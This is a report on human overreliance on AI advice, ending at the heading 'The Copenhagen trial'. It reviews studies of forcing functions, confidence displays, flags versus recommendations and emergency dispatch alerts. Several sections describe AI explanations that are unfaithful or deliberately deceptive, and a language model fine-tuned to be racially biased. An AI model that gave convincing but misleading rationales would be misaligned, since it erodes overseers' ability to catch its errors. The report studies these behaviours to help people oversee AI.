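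The remaining studies changed other parts of the balance. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, as the account predicts when *L* goes up. When participants could trade part of their reward for an explanation, they gave up more for the line than for the written path, and more in a medium maze than in an easy one. In an exploratory study, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, and a real product is unlikely to work this way, because software that can detect its own illegal move could pick another exit.

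Unlike most explanations, the maze line is a complete argument for the answer, so anyone who follows it to the end without hitting a wall knows that the answer is right. Yellow highlighting on "cardiac arrest" shows the dispatcher what set off the alert, but not whether the father's heart has stopped. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary highlighting is incomplete in this way, that their explanations were "perfect", and that little was at stake. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify that an answer is correct.

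The account fits the experiment with tutors, who took longer to judge a remark when they saw an AI explanation than when they worked without AI. The explanation was therefore unlikely to make the task easier.

Sometimes no display can make checking easy. According to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), independent verification is effectively impossible at the moment of decision in many decision-support settings. A dispatcher, for example, can't examine the father. Colleagues can also influence whether people check. In a computer simulation described in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), making checking easier did not help on its own when simulated users saw others using AI output without checking it, but making the checks visible did. The simulation had no human participants, so it only suggests something to try, such as showing teachers which comments their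 colleagues have verified.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an output without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls features that do this "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how professionals in these fields use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement.

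In Buçinca and colleagues' online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

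- They gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.

The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
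| Overreliance | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but did not raise overall accuracy. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. People caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who saw no advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* describes the same pattern across several studies, in which forcing and related methods reduced overreliance without making people better at telling when to rely on the AI.

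Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The people who performed best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system least. The direct comparison between designs is less clear, because only people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less. This group also benefited most from forcing, which significantly improved their complete answers (ingredient and replacement) when the AI was wrong, but not those of other participants.

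The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no reason to choose the slowest. A thirty-second wait per comment would add 15 minutes to a set of thirty comments, and a dispatcher can't wait that long. A button takes one click. Asking for the overseer's own answer makes them do the full task each time, which removes most of the reason for having the AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

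A later experiment shows that answering alone first can be weak protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers and changed 62 of their 1,193 right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right about 77% of the time.

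Chen, Luo and Sra also split the participants into six groups of 18, each with a different kind of support. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw confidence levels, but not in the groups that answered reflective questions from the AI or gave feedback on its answers. The groups are too small to rank the displays, and the paper contradicts itself on whether text or visual explanations raised accuracy.

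### Highlighting, confidence figures and counterfactuals

Leaving out the explanation is reasonable when the overseer can check the output directly, as Summers did in Arkansas. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems, and only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. They did need to know how a system fails and misleads. For the dispatcher, knowing that the alert responds only to words may be more useful than a paragraph of explanation on every call.

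Highlighting takes a second or two to read and tells the overseer where to look. It works best when the error is visible in the highlighted passage or right next to it, as with "he had a cardiac arrest two years ago". It can't help with something the AI missed, because a cardiac arrest that raises no alert leaves nothing to highlight. There is also no passage to highlight for the comment "You do not address any counterargument", because it is about something supposedly absent from the essay.

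A confidence figure is just as quick to read, and it helps the overseer decide which outputs to check. In the essay example, a comment with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 24 seconds, so it isn't worth spending four minutes rereading the essay. At 30%, the expected loss is six minutes, so the teacher should reread it. This only works if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the outputs marked "70%" are right. An organisation can test this by grouping past outputs by confidence figure and counting how many in each group were right.

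Evidence that confidence figures help is mixed. Confidence figures did well in Chen, Luo and Sra's small groups, but adding one to the explanation made no significant difference in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, in which some people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict and others saw an explanation of its uncertainty. Participants found neither type significantly more useful, and neither increased overreliance compared with no explanation.

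A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. "Without the words 'cardiac arrest', there would be no alert" would help the dispatcher, who knows that those words referred to the past. Such an explanation takes longer to read than a highlight, and it describes the software's behaviour, not the patient's condition. It is little use to someone who doesn't know whether the named factor should matter.

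In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of counterfactual explanation with 236 online participants who estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw a point counterfactual, which gave one set of exact changes that would lower the AI's price by €50,000, such as a living area of 95 square metres. Another saw an interval counterfactual, which gave ranges, such as 90 to 100 square metres. A third group saw how much each feature had counted towards the price, and a fourth saw no explanation.

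Only the people shown intervals estimated prices significantly better than those shown no explanation. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. People shown intervals were no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. They left more of the estimates to the AI when they had the choice, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

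Handing more estimates to the AI was usually sensible, because it tended to make smaller errors than the participants. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the study can't show whether intervals help people notice a bad estimate. The intervals did not add much time, as sessions lasted about 24 to 25 minutes in every group, with no significant difference.

### Asking the system questions

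A chat window lets overseers ask for the explanation they want. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat window with a dashboard of charts and figures, both drawing on the same underlying explanations. The 57 participants acted as drone operators and judged 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks. All had experience with AI or machine learning, which most dispatchers and teachers lack, and the paper does not describe them as working drone operators.

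The AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. Participants judged each alert before and after using their display, so the researchers could measure how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
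| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both displays raised accuracy, mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The dashboard group did slightly better than the AI would have done alone (0.70), and the conversation group did about the same as the AI. When the AI was wrong, people in the conversation group who had been right switched to its answer about nine times in ten. People still rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90).

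Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the AI's advice easier to accept without looking at the data. With 19 people per group, the difference in accuracy between the dashboard and conversation groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers deliberately made the AI's confidence figures unrelated to whether it was right, so participants could not use them as a shortcut, as they might with a well-calibrated system.

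A fact-checking button may not be enough to protect people from a chatbot's errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more with a warm, friendly version of the chatbot when it was wrong.

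Questioning an AI in a chat window takes time. A dispatcher can't type questions while a caller is describing symptoms, though a supervisor reviewing the call the next day could. A teacher might use the chat window for one disputed grade, but not for thirty comments.

### Naming the action or describing the case

The wording of advice matters even when the underlying output is the same. A prescriptive recommendation names the action to take, while a descriptive flag reports a feature of the case. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people they call non-experts, recruited through social media and university mailing lists.

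Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

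One group had no AI. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased model, phrased as either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). To make the biased model, the researchers further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 2,000 short sentences. It then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

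The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean about 40% for African-American men. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

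| | No AI | Recommendation, unbiased | Recommendation, biased | Flag, unbiased | Flag, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians / non-experts in group | 102 / 108 | 87 / 114 | 90 / 103 | 80 / 94 | 79 / 97 |
| **Police for African-American vs Caucasian men** | | | | | |
| Clinicians | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Non-experts | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
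| **Police for Muslim men vs religion not mentioned** | | | | | |
| Clinicians | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |
| **Police when the AI suggested it vs when it did not** | | | | | |
| Clinicians | – | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
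| Non-experts | – | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Without AI, neither group treated the men significantly differently by race or religion. When the biased model gave recommendations, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and clinical expertise did not visibly help. The disparities disappeared when the same model gave flags instead. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough freedom to correct for the model's shortcomings and keep their original, unbiased judgement.

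The last two rows suggest a less encouraging explanation for the non-experts. They hardly responded to the flag even when it came from the unbiased model (1.18, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.73). The flag may have removed the harm by removing the AI's influence, in which case it would also have removed any benefit, such as warning them about a violent patient.

The clinicians' results support the authors' conclusion better. They responded to the unbiased flag (1.57) but not to the biased one (0.87), as people with good judgement would. But by a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between those two figures is of borderline statistical significance. Adam and colleagues also note that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, so the clinicians may have discounted it for that reason, without noticing any bias.

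By the same rough calculation, the biased flag produced a significantly smaller disparity than the biased recommendation for Muslim men in both groups. For African-American men, the difference between the two styles could be due to chance.

Two features of the design also limit the conclusion. The flag appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence, while the recommendation groups got advice on every call, so the groups differed in how much advice they got as well as how it was worded. The experiment also measured whom people sent the police to, not whether the police were needed. To settle whether flags improve judgement, researchers would need cases with known outcomes.

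The summaries stated race and religion openly, and Adam and colleagues caution that a name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered biases in the group without AI that the text did not. A call centre therefore shouldn't assume its staff would be unbiased without the software.

A flag still seems the better default for a trained operator when a wrong action could do serious harm and she can judge the case herself. Lay users may need to be told what a flag means before it affects their decisions.

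### Matching the display to the job

The choices in this table are starting points for a local test. They are based mainly on online experiments, and no study has compared all of these displays in a working call centre or school.

| Time available | What the overseer knows | Display to try first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Knows the work, such as a dispatcher on a live call | Descriptive flag with the trigger words highlighted; a confidence figure if tests show it is calibrated | Cases the AI misses raise no flag |
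| Seconds | Does not know the subject, such as a caller | No explanation, and a quick way to reach a trained person | The caller may not realise that anything is wrong |
| A minute or two | Knows the work, such as a teacher reviewing comments | Link to the relevant passage, or a contrastive reason she can check against the essay | Claims about something missing have no passage to show |
| A minute or two | Does not know the subject, such as a student doing homework | Short steps that the student can test one at a time, like the line through the maze | The student may accept a step without being able to judge it |
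| Ten minutes or more | Knows the work, such as a supervisor reviewing a call | Own answer first, then a dashboard with the underlying data | People may still drop a right answer when the AI disagrees |
| Ten minutes or more | Does not know the subject, such as a student revising for a test | Own attempt first, then the AI's answer on request | A weak first attempt gives little to compare with the AI's answer |

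## When a fluent explanation is wrong

A link to the third paragraph of an essay shows a teacher the student's own words, whereas an explanation written by the AI can read just as well when its answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. The claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in major league baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT wrote a tidy paragraph for each side, and both paragraphs referred to evidence from Wikipedia and gave his total as 2,326 wins. One ranked him third and the other fifth. Fifth is correct, but some participants believed the explanation that ranked him third.

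### Why the wording doesn't give the error away

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast number of documents, most of them by people. *Truthful AI* (2021) explains that this makes a model only somewhat truthful, because it learns to imitate what people would write, and people write plausible things that are false. GPT-3, an early model, wrote that humans typically use 10% of their brain. People also write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know, which is a poor guide to what a model doesn't know. Developers have since added other kinds of training, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But all of them can easily produce grammatical, confident text, whether or not the facts are right.

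A model's answer can also come before its reasons. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, first recorded which multiple-choice answer a model gave the highest probability, then prompted the model again to explain that answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines. A rationale produced this way supports an answer already chosen, so it won't necessarily include the considerations that led to that answer.

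A model's explanation may not reflect its confidence in an answer. Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain the same correct answer to a physics question while saying it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. It gave matching reasons each time, and its reason for doubt came from the instruction, not from the probability it had given the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from July 2026, warns that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's faults and give users unjustified confidence. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure, and part of the thesis examines whether existing measures are reliable for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. An organisation therefore can't simply trust a vendor's faithfulness score.

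An unfaithful rationale can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a grading tool favours long essays and gives a short one a C, with a rationale that mentions only a weak conclusion. The teacher rereads the conclusion, agrees that it is weak, and approves the grade. She has checked the stated reason, but she hasn't learned that the tool marks down short essays.

### What people go by instead

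Si and colleagues tested how well people cope when they can't judge the content themselves. They recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claim, and each of the other four also saw a different kind of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table splits the participants' accuracy by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

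| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right (%) | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Rationale with verdict | 87 | 35 |
| Rationales for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and rationale with verdict | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people with a rationale were right 74% of the time, against 59% for people who saw only the claim. They took one minute per claim, while people with the passages took two and a half. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with its rationale did worse than people without help, who were roughly guessing on those claims. People with the rationale got 65% of them wrong. This overreliance rate was lower than the 75% for the tutors who saw a rationale.

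Many participants wrote that the rationale looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong rationales as on right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them hesitate.

The length of an explanation affects readers too. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, 301 people estimated how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. In the second set of experiments, the explanation was either a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115. People's confidence rose with each increase in length.

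Longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.57 with the bare statement and 0.54 with the long explanation. They scored about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities held useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

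Danry and colleagues studied how adding a wrong rationale changes the effect of a wrong label. In their experiment, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Half the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only the label "true" or "false", and others also saw a rationale written by GPT-3. The wrong rationales were "deceptive" in the sense that the researchers had GPT-3 argue for the wrong answer, but a reader would see the same kind of text if the AI had simply made a mistake.

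A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a rationale for the label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The honest and deceptive rationales didn't differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers couldn't have used those features to tell them apart.

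People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive rationales. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline believed false ones slightly more after reading a deceptive rationale. This suggests that an organisation shouldn't pick overseers by asking who feels confident, although self-rated knowledge isn't the same as a dispatcher's training.

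Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive rationales are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. This finding is weaker because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest rationale but down three after a deceptive one. The comparison was also not in the plan the researchers registered in advance. A version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

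One of the preprint's own examples shows how easily a wrong rationale gets through. The researchers describe checking their materials carefully, but this example has its labels reversed. It treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives an "honest" rationale about matte black paint. The "deceptive" rationale says the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, which is correct.

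### One wrong answer with three wrong rationales

In this invented case, a woman phones an emergency dispatcher because her husband, who has diabetes, has woken from a nap slurring his words. He is having a stroke, but the AI labels the call "low blood sugar, not a stroke". The AI could give any of three rationales for that label, and the dispatcher would need something different to spot the problem with each.

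An emergency dispatcher's software displays the explanation "He has not eaten since yesterday, so his blood sugar has dropped," but the caller said that the patient had lunch an hour ago. The reasoning would be fair if the premise were true, so the dispatcher won't find the mistake by thinking harder about it. She has to compare the premise with what the caller said. If the software shows the relevant line of the transcript next to the explanation, she can do this in a few seconds, and so could a colleague who hadn't heard the call.

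An AI might justify its label for an emergency call by saying, "He has diabetes, and low blood sugar can cause slurred speech." Both statements are true, and the transcript would confirm the first. But people with diabetes also have strokes, which can cause slurred speech too, so the explanation is no reason to rule out a stroke. To notice this, the dispatcher has to ask whether the explanation could be true even if the label were wrong, and she has to know enough about strokes to answer.

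Suppose the AI's explanation reads, "He has diabetes, skipped lunch, and is sweating and confused." All of this is true and points towards low blood sugar, but the caller also said that one side of her husband's face was drooping, and the AI left that out. Checking the explanation won't reveal the omission. The dispatcher needs to have heard the whole call, or to go through a list of stroke signs regardless of what the AI has written. Highlighting the quoted symptoms could even make things worse by drawing the dispatcher's attention away from the drooping face.

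People seem to be somewhat less persuaded by reasons that don't support the conclusion. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the rationale had this flaw than when it was logically valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the difference was not significant.

### Showing evidence instead of reasons

Si and colleagues compared people who saw GPT-3.5's rationale with people who saw the passages behind it. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with the passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for people with the rationale, but when it was right, the figures were 79% and 87%. Showing the passages instead of the rationale therefore reduced overreliance, but people also benefited less from GPT-3.5's correct answers.

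If those rates hold, the passages give better overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than 30% of the time (8 / (8 + 19)). At GPT-3.5's error rate of 22%, they are worth choosing if following a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. They also take an extra minute and a half per item, or about 45 minutes for thirty essay comments.

Showing people the passages and the rationale together didn't solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. That was not significantly better than with the rationale alone, and it was 11 percentage points below the passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

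*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the fact-checking study mentioned in the discussion of confidence figures, had more hopeful results. Its 208 participants looked at eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

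| | Verdict rationale | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right (%) | 76 | 71 | 73 |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong (%) | 39 | 32 | 36 |
| Opened all the evidence (%) | 57 | 55 | 83 |

The differences in use of the verdict were not significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations were easier to check because they referred to specific parts of the evidence. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic that way. But people who saw an explanation were also much less likely to open all the documents, so they could miss a fact the AI had left out if it was in a document they skipped.

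Overreliance of 32% to 39% is much lower than Si and colleagues' 65%, but the two tasks are different. Participants lost nothing by choosing "do more research", whereas a dispatcher who does more research leaves a caller waiting. Participants chose it for about a quarter of the correct verdicts. Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance.

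In early trial sessions run by Warren and colleagues, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. To keep their attention on the AI, the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. For a teacher with one disputed grade, reading the evidence and ignoring the AI might be a good outcome, though the AI's purpose would then be unclear.

Evidence can have the same gaps as a rationale. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the passages contained everything needed to judge the claim only about 82% of the time. When something was missing, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people who relied on the passages also became less accurate. A dispatcher who sees only the parts of a call that the software selected faces the same risk.

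### Sources and visible contradictions

Warren and colleagues describe an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which people answered questions with an AI's help. Explanations encouraged overreliance. When the AI listed sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers.

Yet people opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, so the sources may have helped more by looking credible than by what they contained. Kim and colleagues had vetted the sources for accuracy, but an ordinary chatbot can cite a weak or nonexistent source, and a link that nobody opens could make a wrong answer more convincing.

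People still judge documents on more than their content when the source names are removed. Warren and colleagues left out the names to avoid bias, but some participants guessed at the documents' quality from their language and format, and many treated statistics as a sign of credibility. A school that shows students evidence should probably name the source and say why it is there.

A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still catch a contradiction. One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Contradictions like this were the most common reason people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, at 41%. Kim and colleagues also linked inconsistencies to lower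 overreliance in their experiment.

This protection depends on the AI's wrong rationales containing slips that a lay reader can catch. The models in these experiments are several generations behind those of late 2026. Better models are likely to be wrong less often, but their wrong rationales will probably contain fewer such slips.

Designers can expose disagreement by asking the model to argue both sides, as Si and colleagues did with the claim about Torre. Sometimes the two rationales agreed, which showed participants that the model had no good case for one side. When GPT-3.5's ordinary verdict was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw a single rationale. When the verdict was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Both differences were significant. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy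 only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. It also did not significantly beat showing only the passages. It is therefore useful only for unreliable systems, or for decisions where following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

### Wording that admits doubt

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were least confident in an AI's answer when it included "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". The wording was independent of whether the answer was right, so a product that hedged every answer would make people rely less on its right answers as well as its wrong ones. The wording has to be calibrated to how likely each answer is to be right, as a confidence figure does.

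Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if the confidence expressed in an AI's wording matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the ratings where it did. In this simulation, people's confidence was closer to the AI's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not get more accurate. Most participants knew little about the topics. Across these experiments, when participants replaced the AI's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI would have been right 39% of the time. A lay user who learns that an answer is doubtful may not know a better one. The warning is more useful if it comes with a way to reach someone who knows the subject.

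Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help much more than giving a certainty figure alone. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty explanations did not significantly change overreliance, and some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

### Arguing against the AI when trust is high

The remedies so far treat every user alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted what the screen showed to how much the person trusted the AI at that moment. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

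Even the doctors' decisions depended heavily on how much they trusted the AI. When their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one, they switched to the AI's 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed a counter-explanation, a short text written by GPT-4o with one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, whenever trust was above 8. The AI's answers were simulated. In these moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and final decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, so a loss of justified reliance didn't offset the drop in overreliance. In Si and colleagues' experiment, neither the passages nor the two-sided rationales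 reduced overreliance without such a loss.

Timing seems to be part of the reason. People who saw a counter-explanation with every answer benefited less, and when the AI was overconfident, they did worse at high trust than people who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading closely when the text is always there. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced errors, without anyone having to write or check text.

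Ordinary rationales, which give reasons in favour of the AI's answer, reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low (below 5). Persuasive reasons can help when people are about to dismiss good advice, though they are a problem when people already trust the AI too much.

The researchers then tried the method on the science questions with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 people. The model answered each question ten times. If trust was high and any of the ten answers differed from the majority, the participant saw the reasoning for a differing answer. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. But if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the method can't provide a counter-explanation.

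The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public per condition. The method also needs a trust rating after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the interaction, but none of their estimates reliably picked out moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer before each rating. A dispatcher usually takes the next call without knowing how the last one turned out, so her trust may stay high long after the AI has started making mistakes.

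## AI alerts in the emergency call centre

In Copenhagen, a call to the emergency number 112 starts with the police, who take about 15 seconds to hand it over to a medical dispatcher. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports how calls about cardiac arrest then proceeded. Software monitoring the call identified a suspected arrest after 83 seconds on average. The dispatcher recognised it after 103 seconds and began telling the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) after 151.

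The software therefore recognised the cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did. If she would have recognised it anyway, spending more than 20 seconds checking the alert loses all the time it could have saved. She also has to read any on-screen explanation within those 20 seconds, while listening to the caller and asking questions.

### Where AI enters a call

Cardiac arrest alerts are one of five ways AI can be involved in a call. In the table, the times for alerts and priority advice come from trials, and the other times are estimates.

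| Where AI enters | What the dispatcher can check | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of non-emergency calls | Nothing, until the system transfers the call | None before the transfer |
| Transcription | The text against what she has just heard | 2–3 seconds |
| Translation | Whether the answer fits her question | About 10 seconds, for one more question |
| Condition alert | Whether the patient is awake and breathing normally | About 20 seconds |
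| Priority advice | The notes on each waiting patient, and the opinion of the nurse who took the call | About a minute and a half |

AI screening takes place before a dispatcher joins the call, as on the non-emergency lines in San Diego County and Craighead County. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that staff shortages are one reason call centres are adopting AI. It cites a survey of 774 centres, where one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022. A dispatcher can't check a call that never reaches her, so safety depends on the system transferring doubtful calls and on callers being able to ask for a person.

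Someone who heard the caller can correct a transcript error more easily than a supervisor who opens the text an hour later. Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews the research on AI in ambulance dispatch. In a Brazilian study of emergency calls, the best of three speech models had a word error rate of 42%. In simulated French calls, a model trained on similar calls had a rate of 16%, compared with 36% for the general-purpose model Whisper. A transcript with a low error rate can still contain a dangerous error. If the software drops "not" from "he is not breathing", the error rate for that sentence is only 25%, but the meaning is reversed.

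The dispatcher can check a translation from a language she doesn't speak by asking a yes-or-no question and rephrasing it if the answer doesn't make sense. Hardly any research has examined how well this works. Only one of the 18 studies in the review used machine translation, and that study used written transcripts of South African calls, with a test set of 20 cases.

### The Copenhagen trial

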